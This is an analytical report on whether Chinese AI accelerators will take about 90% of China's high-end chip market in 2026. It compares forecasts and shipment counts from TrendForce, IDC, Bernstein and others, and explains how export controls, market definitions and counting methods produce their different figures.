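# The forecast that Chinese AI accelerators will supply 90% of China's market

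## AI accelerators and who sold them in China before 2026

AI accelerators, or AI chips, are the processors that do the arithmetic of AI models in data centres. The American company Nvidia says it once sold about 95% of those that Chinese customers bought. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm, reported in *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), published on 10 August, that Chinese products were on track to take nearly 90% of the country's high-end market in 2026. Other analysts give much lower figures. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they count as a Chinese AI chip and how they estimate sales that the sellers do not publish.

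### The parts of an accelerator

A language model consists mostly of large tables of numbers, called weights, and running it means repeatedly multiplying those tables by other numbers. An accelerator is a chip, or a card carrying one or more chips, that does thousands of these multiplications at once. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), descendants of the chips that draw video-game images. The rest are largely in-house chips, which cloud and internet companies design mainly for their own data centres. Analysts often call these ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits). *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) puts GPUs at roughly 80% of accelerator revenue worldwide.

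An accelerator's processor can multiply numbers faster than ordinary memory can supply them, so accelerators carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory chips stacked on top of one another right beside the processor. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) compares a stack of the newest generation, at about 1,638 gigabytes a second, with a standard server memory module, at 51. The type of memory also partly indicates which chips the market counts class as "high-end". TrendForce (2025) observed that high-end AI chips rely heavily on HBM while mid-range ones mostly use cheaper graphics memory, though the firm has not published the exact boundary of its category.

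Large models do not fit into the memory of one accelerator, so they run on many accelerators joined by fast links. Chinese companies call a group of dozens or hundreds of accelerators a supernode if the links are good enough for the group to work almost as one machine. Most AI code runs on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, so a customer who switches to another maker's chips has to adapt that code.

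### Training and inference

Training produces a model from data. It takes weeks, occupies many accelerators at once, and benefits from fast arithmetic and high-bandwidth links between them. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests, in two phases. In the first, "prefill", the accelerator processes the whole prompt in parallel, much as in training. In the second, "decode", it generates the answer one token (a word fragment) at a time, and has to fetch the model's weights from memory again for each token.

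Patel and Singh express the difference with a formula called the roofline. A chip's speed cannot exceed the smaller of P and B × I, where P is the most operations the chip can do per second, B is the number of bytes its memory can deliver per second, and I is the number of operations the program performs on each byte it fetches. Training and prefill use each byte many times, so P limits their speed, but decode uses each byte only a few times, so B is the limit and much of the processor sits idle.

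The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 takes up 140 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and the chip must read all of it to generate each token. Eight stacks of HBM3E, the memory in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, deliver at most about 10,000 gigabytes a second, so each read takes at least about 14 milliseconds. A single user would get at most about 70 tokens a second, however fast the processor. Serving many users together lets them share each read of the weights, but each conversation also needs its own working memory, which for this model grows to 43 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens.

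So accelerators can't be ranked by a single number. A chip with modest arithmetic speed and fast memory can be poor for training but good for inference, and Nvidia built such a chip for China.

### How a Chinese chip can contain foreign parts

Separate companies often handle an accelerator's design, manufacture and packaging. The designer draws up the circuits. A foundry, which manufactures chips for other companies, prints the circuits onto silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into pieces called dies. A packaging plant then mounts the dies and memory stacks on a common base. Other companies make the memory, mainly Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea.

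Huawei's Ascend 910C, for several years among the most important Chinese accelerators, has used foreign components. The Canadian firm TechInsights took several samples apart and found dies from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC and components from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). US rules should have prevented TSMC from making the dies, but Huawei had ordered them through other design firms. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cited sources who estimated that Huawei had more than 2 million such dies, according to TrendForce. Each 910C uses two, so that stock would be enough for about a million accelerators.

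Market share figures classify chips by brand. A 910C with Taiwanese silicon and Korean memory counts as Chinese, so a high Chinese share does not prove that Chinese factories could have supplied those chips alone.

### The companies

Nvidia, an American company, is the world's largest seller of accelerators. TrendForce estimates that it had about 70% of the AI chip market in 2025. Its recent chip generations are Ampere (the A100), Hopper (the H100 and H200) and Blackwell. AMD, its main American rival, sells far fewer accelerators, under the name Instinct.

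The most prominent Chinese supplier is Huawei, the telecoms-equipment maker, which designs the Ascend series. Cambricon, an AI-chip specialist, began in Beijing in 2016 as an offshoot of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, listed its shares in Shanghai in 2020, and sells accelerators under the name Siyuan. T-Head is the chip-design unit of Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, and Kunlunxin is that of the search company Baidu. Both parents run large data centres, so it is hard to separate chips made for in-house use from chips sold on the open market. Hygon makes general-purpose server processors as well as accelerators. Moore Threads designs GPUs, and its MTT S5000 went into mass production in 2025, according to Semicon Leaders Asia's *Chinese AI Chip Firms See Big Sales Growth After US Export Curbs* (2026).

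SMIC is China's leading foundry. Companies such as Cambricon rely on it to produce their accelerators, but it designs none itself. Its "N+2" process is broadly comparable to the process TSMC calls 7-nanometre.

### The US export controls, 2022 to 2025

The United States restricted American sales to Huawei in 2019, before it acted against China as a whole. In 2020 it extended the controls to manufacturers in any country that used US technology to make chips for Huawei (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025).

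On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* called the most expansive export-control action in decades. The rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then made two variants for China, the A800 and H800, and slowed the links between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second to stay below the rule's threshold. The variants' computing performance remained strong, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

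A year later the department closed that gap by limiting a chip's total processing performance and its performance relative to its size. This time Nvidia responded with the H20, which had only about 15% of the H200's computing power but very fast memory. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes it as arguably better than the H100 for inference. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025. In December 2024, Washington had also restricted exports of HBM to China, a measure aimed more at Nvidia's Chinese competitors than at its customers.

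By the autumn of 2025, Nvidia needed the consent of both the US and Chinese governments to sell its better chips in China. In April the US government had stopped sales of the H20 by requiring a licence. It reversed course in July, and in August it agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell their China chips in return for 15% of the proceeds. By then China's internet regulator had raised security concerns. The US commerce secretary had also said on television in mid-July that China would get only Nvidia's "fourth best" chips, and in late August the Chinese government told technology companies to stop using the H20. Paoli (2025), in *Nvidia’s China-based rival posts 4,300% revenue jump*, noted that Nvidia had recorded no H20 sales to customers in China in its second quarter, and that a few of those customers had received licences but no shipments had followed. In September China's regulators effectively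 blacklisted another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, the RTX Pro 6000D, and ruled that the company had broken antitrust terms from 2020. In December President Trump approved exports of the H200, which is far stronger than the H20.

### Nvidia's 95%

The figure of about 95% for Nvidia's former share of China's market comes from its chief executive, Jensen Huang. In May 2025 he told reporters in Taiwan that the company's share had fallen from 95% four years earlier to 50%, according to Axios (2025). That October he said it had fallen from 95% to zero, according to Caixin's *U.S. Export Ban Wipes Out Nvidia’s China Market, CEO Says* (2025). In a 2026 interview, which the Associated Press quotes in ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), he said the company had "about 95% market share" before the export controls.

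Each time, Huang was arguing that the controls had hurt American interests, so his round numbers deserve some caution. There is little doubt that Nvidia once dominated the market. His "zero" fits new sales in October 2025 but not the whole year, because Nvidia could sell the H20 for several months. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* reported that IDC, a global market-research firm, counted about 4 million accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, 55% of them from Nvidia and 41% from Chinese vendors. The brokerage Bernstein put Nvidia at about 40% for the same year and Huawei at roughly the same. The two firms' estimates of Nvidia's share differ by about 15 percentage points, even though the year was already over.

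### How analysts count what nobody publishes

IDC, TrendForce and the Taiwanese publisher and research house DIGITIMES sell market data. TrendForce keeps most of its August analysis for paying subscribers, and the price of DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) starts at $1,000. Bernstein writes for investors deciding which shares to buy.

Vendors are among IDC's customers. In *We examine how IDC operates in NZ*, Mitchell (2015) interviewed one of IDC's managing directors and reported that technology companies pay to see their own and their rivals' market shares, and that some executives' bonuses depend on the result. These companies also supply the data, along with distributors and buyers, and IDC cross-checks it within each country and again at the regional level. IDC's *Research methodologies* commits the firm to objectivity and independence. There is no evidence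 that anyone has distorted the China figures, but vendors have both a reason and an opportunity to overstate their sales.

Analysts can avoid relying on vendors' figures by counting at a "choke point", a component that every product needs and few companies make. A former analyst told Fortune (2014) that he tried this on personal computers in 1998. In a market of about 100 million, he found 20 million processors "with no homes", meaning that the official count of computers was far too low. For accelerators, the equivalent choke points are HBM, packaging capacity and wafers, and Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes using them to test sales estimates. TrendForce attributes its doubts about H200 deliveries to "supply chain checks", which are presumably similar, though the public part of its analysis does not explain them.

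Another method estimates unit sales by dividing revenue by price. Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes its workings, applies it to Nvidia, whose revenue is public. Its model gave an estimate of 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs sold outside China through October 2025, about 15% below the 3 million implied by Huang's statement. That error is decent for this kind of work, but Nvidia is the company with the best disclosure.

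Cambricon is one of the few companies whose sales outsiders can check, because its annual report gives total unit sales, which were 117,436 in 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* subtracts about 7,200 cheap chips for small devices, a number estimated from their revenue, and arrives at about 110,000 data-centre accelerators. IDC counted 116,000, so its figure was close for this company at least.

Huawei, the most important company, does not publish a count of its Ascend chips. For 2025, the consultancy SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 Ascend chips of the two main types, Bernstein projected 700,000, and the US Commerce Department projected 200,000. Epoch AI suspects that the department counted only chips made entirely within China, excluding those with TSMC dies or imported memory. If so, the fourfold gap between the highest and lowest estimates comes more from different definitions of a Chinese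 chip than from bad data.

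## The case that Chinese chips take about 90% of the market in 2026

In August, TrendForce forecast that Chinese products would take "nearly 90%" of the high-end segment in 2026. The forecast covers only one part of the market in one calendar year, so it is narrower than most press accounts of it. The part of the article outside the paywall gives the 90% and a summary of the reasons, but not the rise of more than 83% in shipments of Chinese high-end chips that journalists reported with the forecast. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, published on 18 August, includes the 83%. TrendForce News' *China’s AI Chip Makers Make Waves*, on a news site that the firm runs separately from its research team, repeats the 90% but not the 83%. Neither TrendForce page gives a number of chips.

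Headlines stated the forecast more loosely. Tom's Hardware and Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA and AMD Could Fall to 10% of China AI Chip Market* left out both "high-end" and the year. The technology site Wccftech's headline, which NewMaxx (2026) reposted in *NVIDIA and AMD’s China Market Share to Drop to 10% by 2026*, kept the year but left out "high-end". MPAK (2026) wrote in *Китайские компании почти полностью вытеснили AMD и Nvidia*, on the Russian site iXBT, that the foreign share would fall to 10% by the end of the year. That is a weaker claim than 10% for the whole year, because the foreign share could be higher in earlier months.

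Counting all AI chips instead of only high-end ones could also change the answer. If TrendForce's "high-end" category covers roughly the chips that use HBM, it leaves out cards with cheaper graphics memory. Nvidia was reportedly preparing such a card for China, the RTX Pro 5000, which MPAK describes as nowhere near a true AI accelerator but much cheaper and probably legal to export. Strong sales of that card would raise Nvidia's share of all AI chips in China without changing TrendForce's number.

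Tom's Hardware also printed a table of 2025 market shares, with Nvidia at 55% and Chinese suppliers at 41%, and labelled it as TrendForce data. The figures match IDC's count of about 4 million cards. TrendForce estimated the Chinese share for 2025 at 66%, so readers who relied on the table would wrongly conclude that the firm expected that share to more than double in a year.

### How the forecast rose between December and August

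TrendForce had already published at least two forecasts for 2026. The earlier one, *China's CSPs and OEMs likely to Actively Procure H200* (2025), came out on 9 December 2025, just after President Trump approved exports of the H200. It forecast that Chinese chips would take about 50% of the high-end market and that imports, such as the H200 and AMD's MI325, would take nearly 30%. In June 2026 the firm gave a fuller breakdown, which Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* for the South China Morning Post.

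| TrendForce's figures | Market | Chinese suppliers | In-house chips | Foreign chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For 2025, given in June 2026 | AI servers | 46% | 20% | 34% |
| For 2026, given in December 2025 | High-end AI chips | about 50% | not stated | nearly 30% |
| For 2026, given in June 2026 | AI servers | 56% | 23% | 21% |
| For 2026, given in August 2026 | High-end AI chips | nearly 90%, probably with in-house chips | included at left | about 10% |

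TrendForce's December forecast of 50% and its August forecast of nearly 90% probably don't cover the same chips. The shares in the December forecast add up to only about 80%, and TrendForce did not say who would supply the rest. In-house chips probably would, since they had 20% of the AI server market in 2025. The August figure almost certainly includes them. TrendForce describes the new supply as a "dual-track model" of Chinese GPUs and in-house chips, and if in-house chips kept around 23% of the market, the other Chinese suppliers could not reach 90% without them. With in-house chips included, the forecast share for all Chinese-designed chips rose from about 70% in December to 79% in June and nearly 90% in August.

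That is still a large revision, and it may partly reflect a change of category. The June figures describe the "AI server market", while the December and August figures describe the "high-end AI chip market". AI servers can also carry mid-range chips, so June's category may be wider. None of the three public statements specifies whether the shares count chips, servers or money. The last 11 points or so, which TrendForce added in about seven weeks, could therefore reflect new information, a different market definition, or both.

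TrendForce became more pessimistic about the H200. In December it expected Chinese cloud companies and server makers to buy the chip aggressively if exports went ahead, though it warned that Chinese authorities might restrict it. In April, TrendForce's *Rubin Faces Delay Risks Amid Ongoing Supply Chain Adjustments* (2026) forecast that Hopper, the generation that includes the H200, and the new Rubin generation would together make up a smaller share of Nvidia's high-end shipments, partly because of geopolitics. Later that month, its *Server Market Bulletin* (2026) suggested that limits on H200 supply might force ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent towards Chinese suppliers and their own designs. By August there were reports that China might relax its restrictions, but TrendForce still called successful deliveries "highly uncertain".

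In May 2025, TrendForce expected foreign chips to fall from about 63% of China's AI server market in 2024 to around 42% in 2025, with Chinese suppliers at 40%, according to SMM's *China's AI Server Market to See Rise in Local Chip Share* (2025). A year later, it put the 2025 shares at 34% for foreign chips and 46% for Chinese suppliers, so by its own count it had underestimated the shift. This is a single case, and both sets of figures are TrendForce's own, but it is some evidence that the firm does not habitually exaggerate China's progress.

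### What has to happen for the share to reach 90%

The June figures can be used to check whether 83% growth and a 90% share are consistent. Suppose customers in China bought 100 units in 2025, 66 of them Chinese (46 from suppliers and 20 in-house) and 34 foreign. Growth of 83% would raise the Chinese total to about 121. If that is 90% of the market, the whole market is about 134 units, about 13 of them foreign.

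So the market grows by about a third, while foreign shipments fall by about 60%, from 34 to 13. This assumes that the June and August categories match and that both count units.

In December, TrendForce forecast that the high-end market would grow by over 60%, which by the same method gives a market of about 160 units. Nearly 30% of that would be foreign, leaving roughly 112 Chinese units and 48 foreign ones.

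| Units, with the 2025 market set at 100 | Chinese | Foreign | Total | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 66 | 34 | 100 | 66% |
| 2026, from the December forecast | 112 | 48 | 160 | 70% |
| 2026, from the August forecast | 121 | 13 | 134 | 90% |

Between TrendForce's December and August forecasts, the implied number of Chinese chips barely changed, from 112 to 121, while the number of foreign chips fell by nearly three quarters. August's 13 foreign units and December's 112 Chinese units would already give Chinese chips a share of about 90%. The forecast share rose almost entirely because TrendForce stopped expecting the H200 to arrive in quantity, not because it decided Chinese companies could make far more chips.

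The forecast also depends much more on foreign sales than on Chinese output. If Chinese shipments grew by 83% and foreign shipments stayed at 34, the Chinese share would be 78%, close to the June forecast. In April, DIGITIMES forecast that Chinese vendors would ship 2.123 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2026, 136% more than the year before. Even that growth rate would bring the share only to 82% with foreign shipments unchanged. If foreign shipments instead fell to 13 and Chinese shipments didn't grow, the share would be 83%.

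The implied growth of the market is less certain, because it depends on the Chinese share in 2025, s. The 2026 market is s × 1.83 ÷ 0.9 times the size of the 2025 market. If s is 66%, the market grows by 34%. If s is 49%, it stays about the same size, and with IDC's figure of 41%, it shrinks by about a sixth. TrendForce has not published its 2025 share for high-end chips specifically, so a reader can't tell from the two headline numbers whether Chinese customers would get more accelerators in 2026 than in 2025.

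MPAK's article mistakenly gives 83% as the growth of China's whole AI chip market. Tom's Hardware and Digital Citizen both give it as the growth of Chinese high-end shipments. If the whole market grew by 83% and Chinese chips took 90% of it, Chinese shipments would have to rise by about 150%, not 83%.

A 60% fall in foreign shipments is plausible because, according to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia officially shipped no new accelerators to Chinese customers in the first half of the year. But such a fall is hard to reconcile with IDC's count for the same six months, in which Nvidia still had 34% of the market, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

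### TrendForce's reasons

TrendForce gives several reasons for its forecast, the most important being doubt that H200s will be delivered to China. The supply-chain checks behind that doubt are useful evidence if they were done well, because companies that make memory or servers for the H200 would know early whether orders for China were real.

The Chinese government also supports domestic chipmakers. TrendForce writes that the government has "actively encouraged" the use of domestic chips this year, and expects the most promising companies to receive "priority support". In December, TrendForce wrote that government and corporate projects help the leading Chinese designers by giving them customers. The government also decides whether customers may import the H200, a foreign chip.

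TrendForce also points to the supply chain, where it considers China's industry to be maturing in advanced foundry work, advanced packaging and cooling. Cooling matters because supernodes put many hot chips close together. The paid part of the article covers the move towards supernodes at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference.

This part of the case is weaker. Memory is missing from the August list, although in December TrendForce had named access to HBM, along with wafer capacity, as a bottleneck for Chinese chips. The description of another TrendForce product, *2026 China AI Chip Industry*, is more pessimistic. It calls China's access to advanced chipmaking, HBM and advanced packaging severely restricted, and describes a growing gap between supply and demand. These statements don't strictly contradict each other, since an industry can improve and still fall well short of demand,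 but they leave the 83% growth in Chinese shipments looking less certain than the 90% market share. If Chinese shipments rose by only 20%, and foreign shipments still fell to 13 units, the Chinese share would still be about 86%.

The remaining reason is that large internet companies can replace Nvidia's products either by buying from a Chinese supplier such as Huawei or Cambricon or by designing their own chips. According to Deng, TrendForce's research manager Frank Kung expected the in-house segment to "continue to scale up" because of geopolitical uncertainty and Beijing's push for self-reliance. In-house designs give customers a limited alternative if the main suppliers run short, since those chips also need a foundry and memory.

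### Bernstein's forecast

Months earlier, the brokerage Bernstein had predicted that Nvidia's share of China's accelerator market would fall from 66% in 2024 to 40% in 2025 and 8% in 2026, according to an August report in Tom's Hardware. Bernstein's numbers mostly reached the public second- or third-hand. TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025) reported the 8% figure on 5 December, a few days before Trump approved the H200. In January 2026, KrASIA's *Moore Threads and peers bring China AI chip independence closer*, a reprint from Nikkei Asia, attributed the figure to Chinese media citing Bernstein.

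The figure for 2025 changed from 54%, in TMTPost, to 40%, while the 8% stayed the same. The 40% is probably Bernstein's later estimate, because it fits Li's *Huawei matches Nvidia in China's AI chip market*, which reported in January on Bernstein's view of the two companies.

Bernstein's 8% covers only Nvidia, so it isn't directly comparable with TrendForce's 10%, which also includes AMD. According to TMTPost, Bernstein expected AMD to have around 12% in 2026. That makes about 20% for the two American companies and leaves about 80% for Chinese ones, the same total that KrASIA reported. Bernstein's forecast was therefore almost the same as TrendForce's June forecast and about 10 points below the August one. But Bernstein's figure for AMD is much higher than the 4% that IDC counted for the company in 2025. If AMD stayed near 4% and Chinese companies took the difference, their share in Bernstein's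 forecast would rise to about 88%.

Bernstein also forecast supply and demand in dollars, but the public sources for those forecasts are poor. Aigazine, a secondary source, gives figures for three of the years. A forum post by gotodistance in *Chinese semiconductor thread II* repeats most of these figures and adds one for Chinese supply in 2026.

| Billions of US dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
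|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand in China | 37 | not given | 69 | 88 |
| Supply from Chinese companies | 16 | 19 | 39 | 91 |
| Supply as a share of demand | 43% | not given | 57% | 103% |

Other published figures give some reason to trust the forum's $19 billion. Aigazine puts Huawei's 2026 accelerator revenue at roughly $12 billion, and TMTPost puts Huawei's market share at roughly 50%, which together imply a total market of about $24 billion. Chinese supply of $19 billion would be 79% of that, close to the 80% reported in the press. These figures were made public separately but are consistent, as they should be if they all come from the same model.

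Bernstein's figures for 2026 also differ widely from TrendForce's. Bernstein expects Chinese supply to grow by only about 19% in value, while TrendForce expects 83% growth in shipments. Both could be right only if the average price of a Chinese chip fell by about a third, or if the two firms were counting different things. The forum post puts the Chinese share of 2025 sales at 58%, which implies a market of about $28 billion that year, so Bernstein seems to expect total sales to shrink in 2026. Chinese companies would gain share mainly because Nvidia had left and they could not replace all of its sales. The post reports that Bernstein expected a shortage in both 2026 and 2027.

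The 80% is a share of the chips that customers manage to buy, not of the chips they want. Some of the press missed this distinction. KrASIA wrote that China "could meet 80% of its demand with local supply", and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia China market share to drastically decrease from 66% to 8%* put it in much the same way. Unless demand fell in 2026, $19 billion would cover at most about half of what customers wanted.

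Bernstein's earlier work suggests some caution about its dates. Its *中国AI芯片大报告* ("big report on China's AI chips") projected that the industry's supply shortage could end by 2027, a year sooner than in the later forecast. Bernstein also overestimated foreign sales at least once. When the H20 returned to the market in mid-2025, Rasgon and Zhu assumed in *中国AI* that Nvidia could recover roughly $10.5 billion of the $16.8 billion in sales it would otherwise have lost to the ban that year. Nvidia probably recovered little of that, because the Chinese government urged companies that summer to avoid the chip. TrendForce made a similar assumption about the H200 that December and had largely abandoned it by the following August.

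Bernstein's forecast is least certain for 2028. Chinese supply would have to more than double in a single year, from $39 billion to $91 billion, and overtake domestic demand. Wccftech took this as a sign that Chinese companies would start selling accelerators to the rest of the world. According to the forum post, they would supply $82 billion of China's $88 billion demand in 2028, or 93%, which would leave about $9 billion worth of chips for export.

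## The case that the Chinese share is well below 90%, and why the counts differ

IDC counts past shipments. So far it has put the Chinese share at 41% in 2025 and about 64% in the first half of 2026, much lower than TrendForce's forecast. Most public information about these counts comes from Reuters, whose reporters saw both IDC reports.

### IDC's counts for 2025 and early 2026

The Reuters article on 2025, published in Khaleej Times as *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026), gives a total of about 4 million accelerator cards. Nvidia shipped around 2.2 million of them (55%), AMD roughly 160,000 (4%) and Chinese vendors 1.65 million (41%).

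Shipments totaled 2.008 million in the first half of 2026, according to *大厂醒悟了，卷模型不如卖芯片* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Nvidia shipped 678,000 of these (34%), 44% fewer than a year earlier. Huawei came second with 28%.

None of the coverage gives AMD's share for that half. CNFOL's *AI芯片行业* (2026), an industry overview on a Chinese finance site, puts the Chinese share at "about 64%". The figure appears in a paragraph that opens with IDC's data, but it isn't clearly attributed to IDC. 中财网's *AI芯片国产化率升至64% 鸿蒙终端破9500万* (2026) gave the same 64% a month earlier without citing a source. If that figure is right, Chinese companies shipped about 1.29 million chips, which leaves about 2% of the market, or 35,000 to 55,000 chips, for AMD and any other foreign supplier.

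The 64% figure can't be far off. Nvidia's share alone means the Chinese share is at most 66%, and if AMD had kept selling at its 2025 pace of about 80,000 accelerators every six months, the Chinese share would still be 62%.

IDC's growth rates can also be used to estimate shipments in each half of 2025. Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that GPU shipments fell 26% on the year to 991,000 in the first half of 2026, while shipments of other accelerators rose almost 80% to 1.016 million. That implies a total of about 1.90 million in the first half of 2025. Subtracting this from the full-year count gives the total for the second half.

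| IDC's count | All accelerators | Nvidia | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 (derived) | 1.90 million | 1.21 million | 64% |
| Second half of 2025 (derived) | 2.11 million | 0.99 million | 47% |
| First half of 2026 | 2.01 million | 0.68 million | 34% |

In the first half of 2025, all suppliers other than Nvidia shipped about 0.69 million chips. Chinese companies alone shipped about 1.29 million a year later, so their shipments grew by at least about 80%. TrendForce forecast that shipments of Chinese high-end chips would grow by more than 83% over the whole year. The periods and categories differ, but IDC and TrendForce seem to agree roughly on how fast Chinese suppliers are growing. They disagree about how many foreign chips are still arriving.

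The published figures from IDC's count are not fully consistent. Radar Digital reports that Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon supplied 95% of the non-GPU accelerators, which would be about 965,000 chips. But their individual market shares add up to 44% of all shipments, or about 880,000 chips. Rounding explains only part of the difference, so I would allow an error of a few percentage points in any share taken from the press reports.

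### Other estimates below 90%

In July, Goldman Sachs expected Chinese chips to pass 50% of shipments in 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *中國AI晶片加速自主化 2026年本土方案比重望突破50%* (2026). The bank was summarising material from a Chinese industry conference, so the estimate may come more from the speakers there than from its own modelling. "Above 50%" is consistent with both 64% and 90%, but an analyst who expected 90% would be unlikely to describe it that way. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, added that Nvidia remained ahead in training the most advanced models.

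Morgan Stanley's estimate is lower still. In a note of 8 October, it put China's self-sufficiency in AI chips at 35% in 2025 and 45% in 2026, rising to 68% in 2027, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *华为AI芯片中国市场出货量逼近英伟达* (2026). Self-sufficiency usually means domestic supply divided by domestic demand, including unmet demand. If Morgan Stanley uses the term that way, its 45% and IDC's 64% could both be true if customers could buy about 70% of the chips they wanted. But unmet demand is very hard to measure. 虎嗅网 cites a report by China's state broadcaster that demand for computing power is more than ten times supply, which would put self-sufficiency below 10%.

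Buyers' plans also suggest a share well below 90%. *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia's advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers* (Gao, 2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence survey of 60 executives, who expected to spend 46% of their accelerator budgets on Chinese products over the next 12 months, up from 30% at the time of the survey.

A budget share measures planned spending, so it gives an expensive chip more weight than a cheap one. If Chinese chips cost half as much as foreign ones on average, 46% of the money would buy 63% of the chips, about what IDC found. For the same money to buy 90% of the chips, Chinese chips would have to cost less than a tenth as much. Price differences could therefore reconcile the survey with IDC's count, but not with TrendForce's forecast.

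The survey also covers spending plans for the 12 months to mid-2027, and executives don't always spend what they plan to. The respondents worked at software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies, whereas much of the demand for Chinese chips comes from government agencies, telecoms operators and large internet companies, some of which design their own chips. Gao also mentions a state plan to spend about $294 billion on data centres over five years, with Chinese companies supplying at least 80% of core technologies such as chips. A sample of 60 ordinary corporate buyers therefore probably understates the Chinese share of the whole market, by an unknown amount.

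### What Nvidia's 678,000 chips could be

IDC's count for early 2026 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's account of its business. US rules bar Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre chips from China. Nvidia did deliver some H200s to Chinese customers, but its executives put the revenue at less than 1% of its data-centre sales, according to Southern Metropolis Daily. Tom's Hardware had put official shipments in the first half at zero.

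H200s can account for only a small part of the 678,000. Even at an assumed price of $10,000 each, which is low for such a chip, 678,000 H200s would have brought in $6.8 billion. That would be less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue only if this revenue exceeded $680 billion in six months, far more than Nvidia earns.

IDC did not specify which products make up Nvidia's 34% share, or whether they include the Blackwell B200 and B300, as 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) noted. Nvidia had not answered the site's request for comment.

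Some of the chips may be H20s that left Nvidia long before. Distributors and server makers hold stock, and if IDC records a chip when the finished server reaches its buyer, an H20 that Nvidia sold in early 2025 could appear in the 2026 figures. In July, Gao described H20s as becoming harder to find, which suggests some were still on the market. Others may be cheaper cards with graphics memory, which face looser export rules. The count could also include smuggled chips.

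The same puzzle existed in 2025. The derived figures put Nvidia's total at about a million accelerators in the second half of that year, even though the Chinese government was telling companies to avoid the H20 and Jensen Huang was describing Nvidia's share as zero. Either distributors held a very large stock, or IDC counts many chips that Nvidia does not record as sales to China.

Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, told reporters in September that Nvidia's share in China was hard to count, but that Ascend had probably overtaken it according to the data Huawei could collect. Xu has an obvious interest in saying so, but his remark fits a market in which many Nvidia chips arrive through channels that outsiders can't see.

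How to treat these chips is the most important question in the dispute. If Chinese companies shipped 1.29 million accelerators in the half, a 90% share would allow for about 143,000 foreign ones. Subtracting about 45,000 for AMD would leave about 100,000 for Nvidia. IDC's 64% and a 90% share could therefore both be correct for the same six months if only about 100,000 of Nvidia's 678,000 chips were both high-end and visible to TrendForce. That number would have to be even smaller because some of the Chinese chips are not high-end either.

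### Why IDC and TrendForce differ on 2025

The two firms' figures for 2025 were already 25 percentage points apart. Both firms published after that year ended, so the gap can't come only from different expectations about the future.

| | IDC | TrendForce, June 2026 | TrendForce, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | Data-centre accelerators | AI servers | High-end AI chips |
| Measure | Cards or chips shipped | Not stated | Not stated |
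| In-house chips | Counts T-Head and Kunlunxin as vendors | Separate category, 20% in 2025 | Probably included |
| Chinese share, 2025 | 41% | 66% | Not published |
| Chinese share, 2026 | About 64%, first half | 79%, whole year | Nearly 90%, whole year |

If both firms count units and agree on the 1.65 million Chinese chips, TrendForce's 66% implies a market of 2.5 million chips. Only 0.85 million of those would be foreign, about 1.5 million fewer than IDC found. If the firms agree on the number of foreign chips instead, TrendForce must have counted about 4.6 million Chinese chips, nearly three times IDC's number. That is not credible, because published estimates for Huawei, by far the largest Chinese supplier, are around 0.8 million at most. So either the firms differ mainly in their counts of foreign chips, or TrendForce is not counting units.

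In-house chips explain little of the difference between the counts. IDC's count includes about 265,000 chips from T-Head and 116,000 from Kunlunxin, together almost 10% of the market. TrendForce's figure is 20%, but in a market of 2.5 million chips that is 500,000, not far above IDC's 381,000. IDC may miss some chips that internet companies make only for themselves. Tencent, for example, launched its Zixiao 2.0 in July 2026 mainly for its own use and plans to deploy 100,000 by the end of the year, according to 虎嗅网. But adding 100,000 Chinese chips to IDC's count for 2025 would raise the Chinese share by only about 1.5 percentage points.

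The difference between chips and cards could matter more. Press reports describe IDC's 2025 count in cards and its 2026 count in chips, and Huawei's Ascend 910C contains two processor dies. If one firm counted a two-die product as two chips and the other counted it as one, they would report different Chinese shares. But even counting every Huawei unit in IDC's 2025 total as two chips, and every Nvidia unit as one, would raise the Chinese share only from 41% to 51%.

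The remaining explanation is that the firms define the market differently. Cheap Nvidia cards that fall outside the high-end category probably explain much of August's 90%. They explain less of the 66%, because AI servers can carry such cards too. TrendForce may also leave out foreign chips that it can't trace through the supply chain, whereas IDC may hear of them from distributors and buyers. Bernstein's estimate of Nvidia's 2025 share, 40%, lies between TrendForce's figure and IDC's 55%.

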